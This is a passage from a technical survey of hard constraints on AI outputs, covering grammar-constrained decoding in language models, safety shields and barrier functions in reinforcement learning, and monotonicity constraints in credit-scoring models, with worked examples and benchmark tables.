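where h(s) is the chance that the model, without any mask, would go on to finish with a permitted output after token s. Here h is 0.01 for "approve" and 1 for "refuse". Masking gives the exact probabilities only when h is the same for every permitted token.

The same effect can occur in a model that gives every option equal probability. In an example from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), a model writes three binary digits at random, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. The outputs 001, 010 and 100 should be equally likely, but masking produces 100 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a program predict several tokens ahead for the main model to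 check.

The 8% may not be the figure the bank should want either. The model usually recommended conditional approval. Masking drops the condition, which may have been what made the loan acceptable, while exact conditioning relies only on the rare cases in which the model approved without one. Neither figure shows what the model would recommend if the prompt ruled out conditional approvals. Changing the prompt or adding a field for conditions would address the problem more directly than correcting the probabilities.

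### Correcting the probabilities

Sometimes developers want to keep the model's relative probabilities among permitted outputs, for example when they generate many varied samples. The simplest exact method is to generate outputs without the constraint and discard those that break the rule. In the bank example, 10.9% of outputs are permitted, so getting one takes about nine attempts on average. With a strict format, the share may be so small that this method almost never succeeds.

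More refined resampling methods use failed attempts to adjust later sampling. ASAp, for example, records which beginnings led to forbidden outputs and makes them less likely in later samples. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares ASAp with plain masking and with the paper's own method, SHIM, which looks ahead instead.

SHIM estimates the missing factor h. For each grammar, the model first writes 1,000 outputs without a mask. A small statistical model then learns from these how often a given token, at a given point in the grammar, leads to a permitted output. During generation the software multiplies each permitted token's probability by this estimate. Because SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask already permits, the guarantee still holds. These are the average times per output for a 7-billion-parameter model:

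| Method | Logical formulas | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3.4 s | 5.2 s |
| Masking | 3.0 s | 3.9 s |
| Resampling with ASAp | 16.6 s | 80.4 s |
| SHIM, simplest version with all features | 2.5 s | 4.8 s |

On the logical formulas, SHIM's probabilities were four to five times closer to exact conditioning than masking's, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. ASAp was further from exact conditioning than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars. ASAp approaches exact conditioning only gradually, and Özgü and colleagues had to stop it after 100 samples per grammar because it took so long. On an unsimplified database grammar, it needed about 84 minutes for a single output. However, masking was closer to exact conditioning than SHIM on a query that combined two database tables.

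Sequential Monte Carlo methods write many drafts in parallel. Suppose the bank's program starts 1,000 drafts, of which about 900 begin with "approve" and 100 with "refuse". At the next step, the permitted tokens hold only 1% of the model's probability after "approve" but all of it after "refuse". The program gives each draft a weight equal to that share, so the approvals have a total weight of 9 and the refusals 100. It then chooses which drafts to continue in proportion to their weights, and about 8% of those it keeps are approvals, which is the correct proportion. The model has to write all the drafts, however. Ten drafts would take less computation, but there is a 35% chance that all ten would begin with "approve", and reweighting could not then bring back a refusal.

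Developers can also make the correction once, during training. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on outputs it generates under the mask, rewarding those to which the original model assigns high probability and from which the original model can reconstruct the input. This training requires no correct answers. Across three tasks, including translation into a written form of sign language, scores rose by an average of 9.8 points over ordinary masking, with no extra computation at generation time. On two of the tasks, the trained models matched or outperformed sampling methods that generated ten times as much text. Unlike the other corrections, this one is meant to improve the answers, not to reproduce the original model's probabilities.

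### Coverage and speed

The guarantee covers only what the checker enforces, and real checkers do not support every rule that developers write. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 JSON Schemas from real software and tested six tools on most of them. The table gives the share of schemas that each tool's output satisfied. "Medium" schemas have 30 to 100 fields and "hard" ones 100 to 500.

| Tool | Function calls | Medium | Hard |
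|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, schema in the prompt | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| Llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% |

OpenAI's tool ran on the company's own model and the other tools on a small open one, so its row is not strictly comparable. Its figures are low because it rejected most complex schemas. When it accepted a schema, its output complied in 92% to 100% of cases in the three groups shown. XGrammar accepted 69% of the hard schemas but produced a compliant output for only 41% of the ones it accepted. Rejecting a schema is safer than partly enforcing it, because a developer who gets an error message knows that there is no guarantee. If the tool accepts the schema but only partly enforces it, the developer may mistake a soft constraint for a hard one.

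Some failures were only timeouts, especially for Outlines, so Geng and colleagues also ran the tools on an official set of test cases in 45 categories. They checked whether each tool was over-constrained, blocking outputs that the schema permits, or under-constrained, allowing outputs that the schema forbids and so breaking the guarantee. XGrammar was under-constrained in 38 categories, Llama.cpp in seven and Guidance in one. Llama.cpp was over-constrained in 18 categories and Guidance in seven. Geng and colleagues released the benchmark through the Guidance project, so Guidance's lead is worth checking independently. All these results date from early 2025.

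Masking can slow generation down or speed it up. On the function-call schemas, the unconstrained model took 15.4 milliseconds per token, Llama.cpp and Outlines took about 30, and Guidance took 6.4. Guidance saves time where the format allows only one continuation, such as a field name and its quotation marks, because it inserts that text without running the model. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema.

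How a grammar is written also affects speed. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars that permit the same texts always produce the same masks, but the amount of work needed can differ. Their example is a grammar for any string of a's and b's. The work per token stays constant if the grammar's rule adds one letter at a time. A rule that joins two shorter strings allows many ways to build the same text, and for checkers that keep track of all of them, the work per token grows with the square of the text's length.

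### Lost accuracy and its cause

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that language models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker et al., 2026) puts the losses found in such studies at 10% to 30%. In its example, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and may write only a JSON field with the answer. The model writes 27, the value of 2x − 1. When it first writes a draft without constraints, it gives the correct answer, 14.

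They argue that the format disrupts the model's output by forcing it through tokens to which it assigns very low probability, such as an opening bracket where it would normally start a sentence. Letting a 1-billion-parameter model write a draft first raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 15.2% to 39.0%. But much of the gain may come from the space a draft gives the model to work out the answer, which a single answer field does not provide.

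These losses do not contradict the proof that masking can't make a permitted answer less likely, because the proof holds only if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same. A model that has to answer in JSON usually gets a different prompt and may have less room to reason. Will Kurt, who works on constrained decoding, argued in reply to the 2024 study that its prompts and schemas were poor. Geng and colleagues used his prompts for three reasoning tasks, and all four constrained tools scored at least as high as the unconstrained model. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. *The Format Tax* (2026), by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, also traces most of the loss to the prompt, as Nguyen and colleagues report.

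Nguyen and colleagues then tested this directly in October 2026 with eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They compared masked and unmasked generation with identical prompts and required formats, and separated three kinds of constraint:

- Format constraints fix only the structure, such as a JSON object with an "answer" field that can hold any text.
- Validity constraints also use what the question reveals about the answer, for example that it must be a whole number from 0 to 999.
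- Reasoning constraints restrict how the model reasons, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

One task was to join the last letters of four names. The model reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. The validity constraint required exactly four letters.

| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
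| Gemma2-9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The format constraint made almost no difference, because these models already wrote proper JSON at the end of their reasoning. The validity constraint raised scores by as much as 17.4 points. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". With the validity constraint, it could not stop after three letters and wrote "oyaa". The gain was smallest for the largest model, which made fewer such mistakes.

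The output format still affected accuracy. With masks applied in both conditions, Llama3-8B scored 71.0% on the letter task when it reasoned freely first and 2.0% when it had to put its reasoning in a JSON field. On the mathematics problems, the figures were 77.8% and 71.8%. So the loss Tam and colleagues found is real, but it comes from asking a model to reason inside a rigid format, not from removing tokens. Developers can avoid most of it by constraining only the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens per output in these tests.

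Some of the largest gains from format constraints reflect strict scoring. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on the mathematics problems in JSON without a mask and 86.7% with one. Nguyen and colleagues rejected JSON that followed an explanation or had code-block marks around it, although a more forgiving program could have read many of those answers.

Reasoning constraints gave mixed results, as expected from the theory. They can remove the lines of reasoning that lead to the right answer, so the proof's guarantee does not apply to them. The phrase "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

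These were small models and simple formats. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that such results depend on the combination of model, prompt, decoder, schema and validator, so a bank would have to test its own combination.

### Models that fill in several positions at once

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks, predict the likely tokens for every blank at once, fill in a few and repeat, rather than writing from left to right. A checker that treats each blank separately can miss invalid combinations. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are permitted, so a full stop is possible in either position, but a model that fills both at once may write "..".

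Their solution works for any constraint that a finite automaton can express. The program works backwards from the last position, calculating the total probability the model assigns to all permitted endings from each state of the automaton. It can then draw complete permitted sequences in proportion to the model's probabilities. This lookahead is impractical for ordinary language models, but it is possible here because a diffusion model predicts each blank independently of the others within a step. The sampling is exact for each step, but not for the whole process of repeated filling.

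On a test of function calls, the method raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model chose the most likely tokens. When it drew tokens at random, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0%. The method added less than 5% to the running time.

Programming languages need context-free grammars, which are harder to enforce in this setting. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an earlier method could reach a dead end. In C, the brackets after "for" must contain two semicolons. The earlier method ignored how many blanks were left, so it might accept a closing bracket that left room for only one token.

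Their own program fills the remaining blanks with about ten sets of guesses from the model's predictions, and accepts a new token only if a parser confirms that at least one of the resulting texts can still become a valid program. This rarely blocks a good token. In a trial with texts that could be completed, at least one of ten guesses was valid about 98% of the time. Without constraints, Dream-7B's code had syntax errors in up to 23.8% of cases. The new method brought syntactic correctness close to 100% in nearly all the tests, though code with correct syntax can still compute the wrong result.

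### What a grammar cannot secure

Tool calls can also have the right form but the wrong content. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured whether calls were well formed and whether they named the right function with the right arguments. For one Qwen model, masking raised the share of well-formed calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5 points. The Llama and Mistral models already produced well-formed calls every time, and masking did not make their calls more accurate. Other recent papers, such as *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) and *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), therefore score the content of the fields separately from their form.

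A false output can do more harm when it is well formed. If the bank's model writes a muddled paragraph, the program that reads the output will probably reject it and a person will look at the case. But that program will send the refusal letter if the model writes {"decision": "refuse", "missed_payments": 3} about an applicant who has never missed a payment.

A language model can often convey the same meaning when certain words are blocked. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then used a mask to block those two words and permit only alternatives such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, but the models still conveyed the right judgement 76% to 86% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues find this promising for content filters, because a model can say the same thing in acceptable words. But if a bank uses a mask to stop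 its model from insulting applicants, the model may still express the same contempt politely.

A mask can also force a decision when none should be made. If the permitted outputs are "approve" and "refuse", the model has to produce one of them even when the file is empty or belongs to someone else. The specification needs an option such as "hand over to a person", and the model still has to select it in the right cases.

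Masks can enforce rules about content when another program has the relevant facts before the model starts writing. If the repayments would exceed 40% of the applicant's income, the bank's software can remove "approve" from the permitted outputs for that application, so the model cannot approve the loan. The airline could likewise restrict the reservation number to the customer's own bookings. But a correctly formed call to cancel one of those bookings may still break the cancellation policy, so a separate test has to compare the call with the booking record before the call runs.

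## Safe action sets in sequential decisions

Testing each action on its own is not enough if an action determines which options remain later. An airline agent that cancels a booking before finding the customer another seat may break no rule, but it could leave the customer with no way home.

Machines that move have this problem at almost every step. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at speed 3, with three free cells in front of it. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by 1, and then it moves as many cells as its speed. If it keeps its speed, it ends the step undamaged, right next to the wall. But its speed in the next step will be at least 2, so it will crash whatever it does. If it brakes at every step instead, it moves two cells, then one, and then stops.

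A test that checks only for an immediate crash would allow both moves. A limit must therefore exclude the action that makes the crash unavoidable, which comes one step before the crash.

### Computing the set

To find such actions, a program needs a model of the environment that lists the possible next states for every state and action. It then does the following:

1. Start with all the states that are not themselves bad.
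2. Delete any state in which no action keeps every possible next state inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to delete.
4. In each remaining state, permit only the actions whose every possible outcome is also a remaining state.

For a car with a top speed of 3, the program needs two rounds of deletions:

| Round | Deleted states | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed 2 with no free cells; speed 3 with none or one | The car hits the wall even if it brakes |
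| 2 | Speed 3 with two free cells | Braking leads to speed 2 with no free cells, which round 1 deleted |
| 3 | None | |

At speed 3, the car now needs at least three free cells. With exactly three, it may only brake, because keeping its speed would lead to a deleted state. With six, it may keep its speed, because it will have three cells left.

Every remaining state has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to another remaining state. A car that starts in the set can therefore keep driving indefinitely without crashing or running out of permitted actions. A token mask must also avoid dead ends. The set is as large as possible, because failure is possible from any deleted state whatever the controller does.

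Alshiekh and colleagues describe this calculation as a game. The environment can behave in any way the model allows, the controller chooses an action, and the controller wins if it stays safe forever. The remaining states are the ones from which the controller can win.

Their water tank example shows how the method handles rules about time. The tank holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Whenever the valve opens or closes, it has to stay that way for at least three seconds. Each state therefore includes the valve's recent movements as well as the water level, and the game has 602 states. The finished shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could raise the level from 94 litres to 100. It also keeps the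 valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres while the valve has to stay closed.

### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A shield that replaces unsafe actions works even with an already trained agent, and the agent needs no information about the shield. A shield that provides a list of safe actions requires a learning algorithm that accepts one.

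When the shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the trainer has to decide what the agent should learn from the action it chose but never carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the agent for the unsafe choice or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. If the agent gets the replacement's reward, it has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe action. Even punishment doesn't guarantee that it will stop, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

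Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on small simulated tasks:

- A robot on a grid had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting the walls or a moving opponent. Only robots without a shield broke the safety rules, and those with a shield tended to learn faster.
- A car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, and with one it never crashed.
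- In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out. The shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance.
- In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

On the larger of two grids, the only robot that found the best route had a shield, submitted ranked lists of three actions and received no punishment for unsafe choices. The shields for the grids, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute. The experiments show that a shield need not slow learning, but the tasks were simple enough to model exactly or almost exactly, so it remains unclear how well shields work when the model is poor.

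### Risk that cannot be zero

Suppose the car's brakes sometimes fail to respond. A moving car might then never stop, so the algorithm deletes every state in which the car is moving and permits it only to stay parked. This happens even if the brakes fail only once in a million attempts, because the algorithm does not take the probabilities of possible outcomes into account.

A more practical shield permits some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the specification if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky one.

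Pranger and Könighofer tested this on a path beside a pool of lava, where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping sideways. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and seldom fell in. An unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but kept falling in throughout training. In a second test, a patrolling opponent tried to catch the agent. They set the threshold to zero and computed the shield for the opponent's worst possible behaviour. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

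However, a threshold for each action does not limit the total risk. The definition assumes safe behaviour after the action, but the agent may take another risk at the next step. If a shortcut has a 1% chance of causing a crash, it passes a 5% threshold every time. An agent that takes 100 such shortcuts has a 63% chance of crashing (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

### Why no shield can do both

Ideally, a shield would keep the total probability of failure within a stated limit and leave unchanged every policy that already respects it. The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does both when the limit is zero. But *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

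Their example needs only five states. From the start, a robot goes to room 1 or room 2, each with probability 1/2. In each room it can choose a safe action, which leads to a good end, or a fatal one, which always leads to a bad end. The specification allows a bad end with a probability of at most 1/2. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Choice in room 1 | Choice in room 2 | Probability of a bad end |
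|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fatal | Safe | 1/2 |
| B | Safe | Fatal | 1/2 |
| C | Fatal | Fatal | 1 |

Suppose some shield had both properties. Policy A respects the limit, so the shield must allow the fatal action in room 1. Policy B respects it too, so the shield must also allow the fatal action in room 2. But then the shield allows everything policy C does, and policy C always ends badly. This contradicts the guarantee, so no such shield exists.

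A shield has information only about the current run. Policies A and C have behaved identically in room 1 and differ only in what they would have done in room 2, which this run will never reach, so the shield cannot tell them apart. This problem disappears when the limit is zero, because any action that can lead to failure is then forbidden, whatever the policy would do elsewhere. An engineer could also tell A from C by reading the whole policy in advance, but the main attraction of a shield is that it works without anyone having to understand the policy.

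### Giving up part of the guarantee

A shield for probabilistic risk therefore has to make some assumption about the paths that the agent did not take. Heck and colleagues describe three kinds:

| Shield | Assumption about the other paths | Where it allows the fatal action | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The agent would have acted as safely as possible | Both rooms | It never changes a safe policy, but the total risk can exceed the limit |
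| Pessimistic | The agent would have acted as dangerously as possible | Neither room | The total risk stays within the limit, but the shield changes some safe policies |
| Saturated | The shield itself will restrict the agent there | One room, chosen in advance | The total risk stays within the limit, and allowing any further policy would break it |

The optimistic shield keeps a running total, to which each choice adds its extra risk compared with the safest choice, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. It allows the agent's choice as long as the total does not exceed the limit minus the lowest risk any policy could achieve. The fatal action in room 1 adds 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, which is exactly the limit, so the shield allows it. The same calculation applies in room 2, so the shield allows policy C.

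A saturated shield can also split the allowance between the rooms. For example, it could let the agent choose the fatal action with a probability of up to 0.3 in room 1 and up to 0.7 in room 2, since 1/2 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 1/2. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they give no method for computing one directly. Instead, they start with a safe shield that allows only the safest actions and make it gradually more permissive. A program goes through a log of situations and the agent's choices in them, and adds each choice to the shield if even the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield would allow stays within the limit. The order of the log matters because an unimportant choice near the beginning can use up the allowance.

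The program can also build the shield while the agent is acting. It blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next run onwards. Changing the shield during a run would be unsafe, because the program would then allow the fatal action in room 1 when a run reached room 1 and in room 2 when a run reached room 2, and the combined behaviour would again be policy C.

The table shows some of their results for agents trained to earn rewards without regard for safety. Each cell gives the probability of failure, followed in brackets by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

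| Task and limit | No shield | Classical shield | Threshold on each action | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 10% (20%) |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (about 100%) | 5% (85%) |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (about 100%) | 20% (66%) |
| Larger drone task, 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 20% (74%) |

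The threshold shield often behaved either like the classical shield or as if there were no shield. In the larger drone task it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the shield built from a log, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. Shields built during operation were nearly as permissive as those built from logs.

Logs are less useful if the agent rarely does the same thing twice. For an agent that moved at random in the smaller drone task, the log-based shield allowed no more actions than the classical one (72%). A variant that considers the current state but not the history allowed 81%, with a 2.7% risk of failure. In most other cases, the log-based shield came close to its highest permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. The shields built during operation handled at least 700 decisions per second, compared with more than 2,000 for the classical shield.

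### Continuous actions and barrier functions

A steering angle or a motor's thrust can take infinitely many values, so a program cannot list the permitted ones. It can describe them with an inequality instead, and replace an action that violates the inequality with the nearest one that satisfies it. Engineers call this projection. In symbols, the replacement for a proposed action a is

ã = argmin dist(a, â), over the actions â that are safe in the present state,

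where dist measures how far apart two actions are.

A control barrier function is one way to obtain the inequality. It is a function h of the state that is zero or more in the states that the system should stay in and negative elsewhere. The rule is that h may fall, but only at a rate in proportion to its present value:

dh/dt ≥ −αh, for some fixed α above zero.

The system can move quickly towards danger while it is far away but must slow down as it gets closer. At the edge of the safe region, where h is zero, it must not go any further.

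Suppose a robot's position x must stay at or above 0, and the controller sets its velocity u directly. With h = x and α = 1, the rule becomes u ≥ −x, because dx/dt = u. If the robot is at x = 0.5 and the controller proposes a velocity of −2, the nearest permitted value is −0.5, so the robot moves at −0.5 instead. If the controller keeps proposing −2, x falls to about 0.18 after one second and 0.07 after two. In general, x is at least x(0)·e^(−t), which never goes below zero.

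This guarantee holds only if the program keeps correcting the velocity. If the program set the velocity to −0.5 and held it for two seconds, the robot would end up at position −0.5, outside the permitted region. With α = 1, the program has to update the velocity at least once a second.

The barrier function also has to reflect what the machine can do. A driver controls a car's acceleration, and braking does not change its distance from the wall at once. Distance alone is therefore not a suitable barrier function. A better one is

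h = d − v²/(2b),

where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and b is the strongest possible braking. The second term is the car's stopping distance. At 10 metres per second, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from the wall, h is zero and the rule requires full braking. This is the continuous counterpart of the grid car that has three free cells at speed 3.

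In many machines the action enters the equations of motion linearly. Finding the nearest permitted action is then a quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. Finding a valid barrier function is usually harder. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

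*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares three ways of keeping an agent inside the same safe set. Masking lets it choose only from safe actions, replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one, and projection swaps it for the nearest safe one. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and hold a simulated quadrotor steady despite random disturbances. The researchers ran each of five learning algorithms ten times per method.

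All three methods prevented every violation. Unprotected agents kept violating the rules even after their learning levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement produced the highest average reward and required the least frequent intervention.

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which usually lies on the edge of the permitted set. This leaves the agent with fewer safe actions at the next step, and after a few corrections in a row there may be hardly any left. Small rounding errors can also leave the projection problem with no solution, so the program needs a fallback. Masking was easy and effective when the agent had a short list of actions. It is harder with continuous actions, because the agent needs a description of the whole safe set and current methods can handle only simple shapes.

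Agents did best when they lost some reward during training each time the safety mechanism changed their action. With this penalty, they relied less on the mechanism, and they earned more reward on average than agents without any protection.

These results come from two small stabilisation tasks, and findings from other studies that the survey cites are mixed. In a driving experiment, masking led to slightly faster learning than projection. In an energy system, a fixed fallback action worked better than a random safe one. The benchmark also measures mainly how well agents learn, but once a car is on the road, its passengers would probably prefer the nearest safe steering angle to a random one.

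### When the model is wrong

These guarantees hold only if the model is right. Suppose the car's sensor reports three free cells when there are really two. The shield makes the car brake, as it should, but the car still crashes because speed 3 with two free cells is not a safe state. If engineers know that the sensor can be wrong by one cell, they can subtract one from every reading. The car will then be safe, but it will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

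The same trade-off applies to the rest of the model. To support a hard guarantee, a model has to cover everything the real system might do, including disturbances and measurement errors. It can still be much simpler than the real system. The water tank model, for example, needs only the upper and lower limits of the flows. But every extra possibility a model includes may rule out actions that would in fact have been safe.

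The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has to work only in environments that fit its model. If the environment does something that the model excludes, the game counts as won for the controller, and the shield permits every action from then on. If the tank sprang a leak and lost 2 litres per second, the shield might stop protecting it just when it was most in danger. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a remedy by Fulton and Platzer, who add a monitor that compares each observed change with the model's predictions. The monitor can detect that the model is wrong, but somebody still has to decide what the machine should do next.

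Other people and machines are especially hard to model. If a car's model allowed other drivers to do anything, the safe set might be empty, since no action the car takes can guarantee that it won't be hit from behind. Engineers therefore often use a weaker specification, under which a collision is not a violation if another driver caused it and the car could not have avoided it.

### The cost of computing the set

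The basic algorithm has to consider every state, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. If each variable has 100 possible values, a system with two variables has 10,000 states. The benchmark quadrotor has six variables, so it would have a trillion. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a widely used method for continuous systems, becomes impractical with more than four variables, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Other methods scale better but can represent only certain shapes of safe set.

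One remedy is to leave out of the model whatever does not affect safety. A delivery robot's model needs the positions of walls and people, but not the contents of the parcels. Pranger and Könighofer point out that producing such a model takes considerable effort and expertise, which is one reason few developers use shields. Their software generates the model automatically for a family of grid worlds and connects the shield to standard training programs. The software still has to list every state, so it suits only small environments.

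A program can also avoid computing the whole set by testing one action at a time against a fallback plan. In the car example, it checks whether the car could make the proposed move and then brake to a stop before the wall. If so, the move is safe. Otherwise, the car brakes at once, which the previous check showed to be safe. This test is fast enough to use on the road, but because it considers only one fallback, it may reject a safe action, such as a move after which the car could no longer stop in time but could still steer around the wall.

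### Shields learned from data

A shield for probabilistic risk requires probabilities that are often unknown. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that engineers know which next states are possible but not how likely they are. The program counts outcomes while the agent learns, estimates a range for each probability and recomputes the shield every 1,000 runs.

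Suppose the data show that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. The robust shield blocks actions that the agent has rarely tried, so the agent never collects the data that might show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore have the agent choose at random 5% of the time from all actions, including those the shield forbids, which makes the shield a soft constraint during training.

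In one test, a craft earned rewards for visiting points near a gravity well that could pull it in. These are the results of the final policies:

| Shield | Unsafe runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 30.4 |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 4.5% | 19.9 |
| Computed from learned probabilities | 3.9% | 8.3 |

The learned shield was about as safe as the one based on the true probabilities, but the craft earned less than half as much with it. Robust estimates did not always lead to safer policies. In a task about avoiding aircraft collisions, the agent found a mediocre route early on. Because there was plenty of data about that route, the shield rated it safer than routes the agent had hardly tried, and kept the agent on it.

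These shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead to save computation. Brorholt and colleagues varied that number in the gravity task and in a second task, crossroads. In crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps.

| Steps ahead | Unsafe runs, crossroads | Unsafe runs, gravity | Average reward, gravity |
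|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 125 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 5.2 |

In the crossroads task, a shield with a 75-step lookahead was no better than no shield, because the agent committed to the dangerous road before the shield could block it. The car at the wall has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a test that checks only one step ahead lets it keep its speed.

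In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) assess the safety of whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, without a full model of the environment. Their program estimates from experience how likely the agent is to complete each manoeuvre safely. It multiplies the policy's probability for each manoeuvre by this estimate and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous shortcut a probability of 0.9 and a detour 0.1, and the estimates of their safety are 1% and 90%. The products are 0.009 and 0.09, so after rescaling the agent still takes the shortcut about 9% of the time, which makes the method a soft constraint, although researchers call it a shield.

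This approach can still prevent many violations. Ascari and colleagues tested it in a simulated town where the agent had to avoid pedestrians and had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move by mistake. An agent that learned its safety estimates during training committed 75% fewer violations than one whose shield considered only the next step. With estimates learned beforehand, the reduction was 98%. But learning them beforehand requires driving data, and an agent may cause accidents while collecting that data in the real world.

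## Limits on scores and classifications about people

A bank usually decides on a loan application once, so it doesn't have to plan a series of later moves. The 40% rule on repayments limits each such decision. But checking some of the limits that people want for loans, hiring or diagnosis requires looking at more than the decision itself. A monotonicity constraint compares an applicant's score with the score she would have had on a higher income. Group fairness constraints compare rates, such as the approval rates of two groups. When the system is too uncertain, abstention rules stop it from deciding and pass the case to a person.

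### Scores that may not fall when income rises

A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction in which an input can move the score. If f estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, an increasing constraint on income requires

f(x₁, ..., income, ..., xₙ) ≤ f(x₁, ..., income′, ..., xₙ) whenever income ≤ income′,

with all the other inputs unchanged. Without the constraint, a model may learn an accidental dip in its training data and score an applicant on £31,000 below an otherwise identical one on £30,000. The guarantee covers every possible pair of such files, including files that nobody has ever submitted. It doesn't require the score to rise by any particular amount, and it doesn't cover two people who also differ in other ways.

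The condition "all else equal" needs care when one input depends on another. If the file lists both income and repayments as a share of income, a pay rise changes both. The bank has to constrain both inputs, or a real pay rise could still lower the score.

### Enforcing the order in trees and neural networks

Many credit models are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. If raising an applicant's income never lowers the output of any tree, it never lowers the sum, so the training program only has to enforce this rule on each tree as it grows. When a tree splits applicants by income, the program sets a ceiling on scores in the low-income branch and a floor in the high-income branch. Later splits must stay within these bounds.

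*A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) shows that the height of the ceiling matters. Its example is abstract but works equally well with credit data. Suppose the first split gives low-income applicants a score of 0.3 and high-income applicants 0.6. The tree then splits the high-income branch by savings, giving 0.5 to applicants without savings and 0.8 to those with savings. The right score for low-income applicants with savings is 0.7.

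- LightGBM, a popular training program, at that time put the ceiling halfway between 0.3 and 0.6, so these applicants got 0.45.
- A less strict method uses the lowest score in the high-income branch as the ceiling, which gives them 0.5.
- A slower method compares them only with high-income applicants who also have savings. The ceiling is then 0.8, and they get 0.7.

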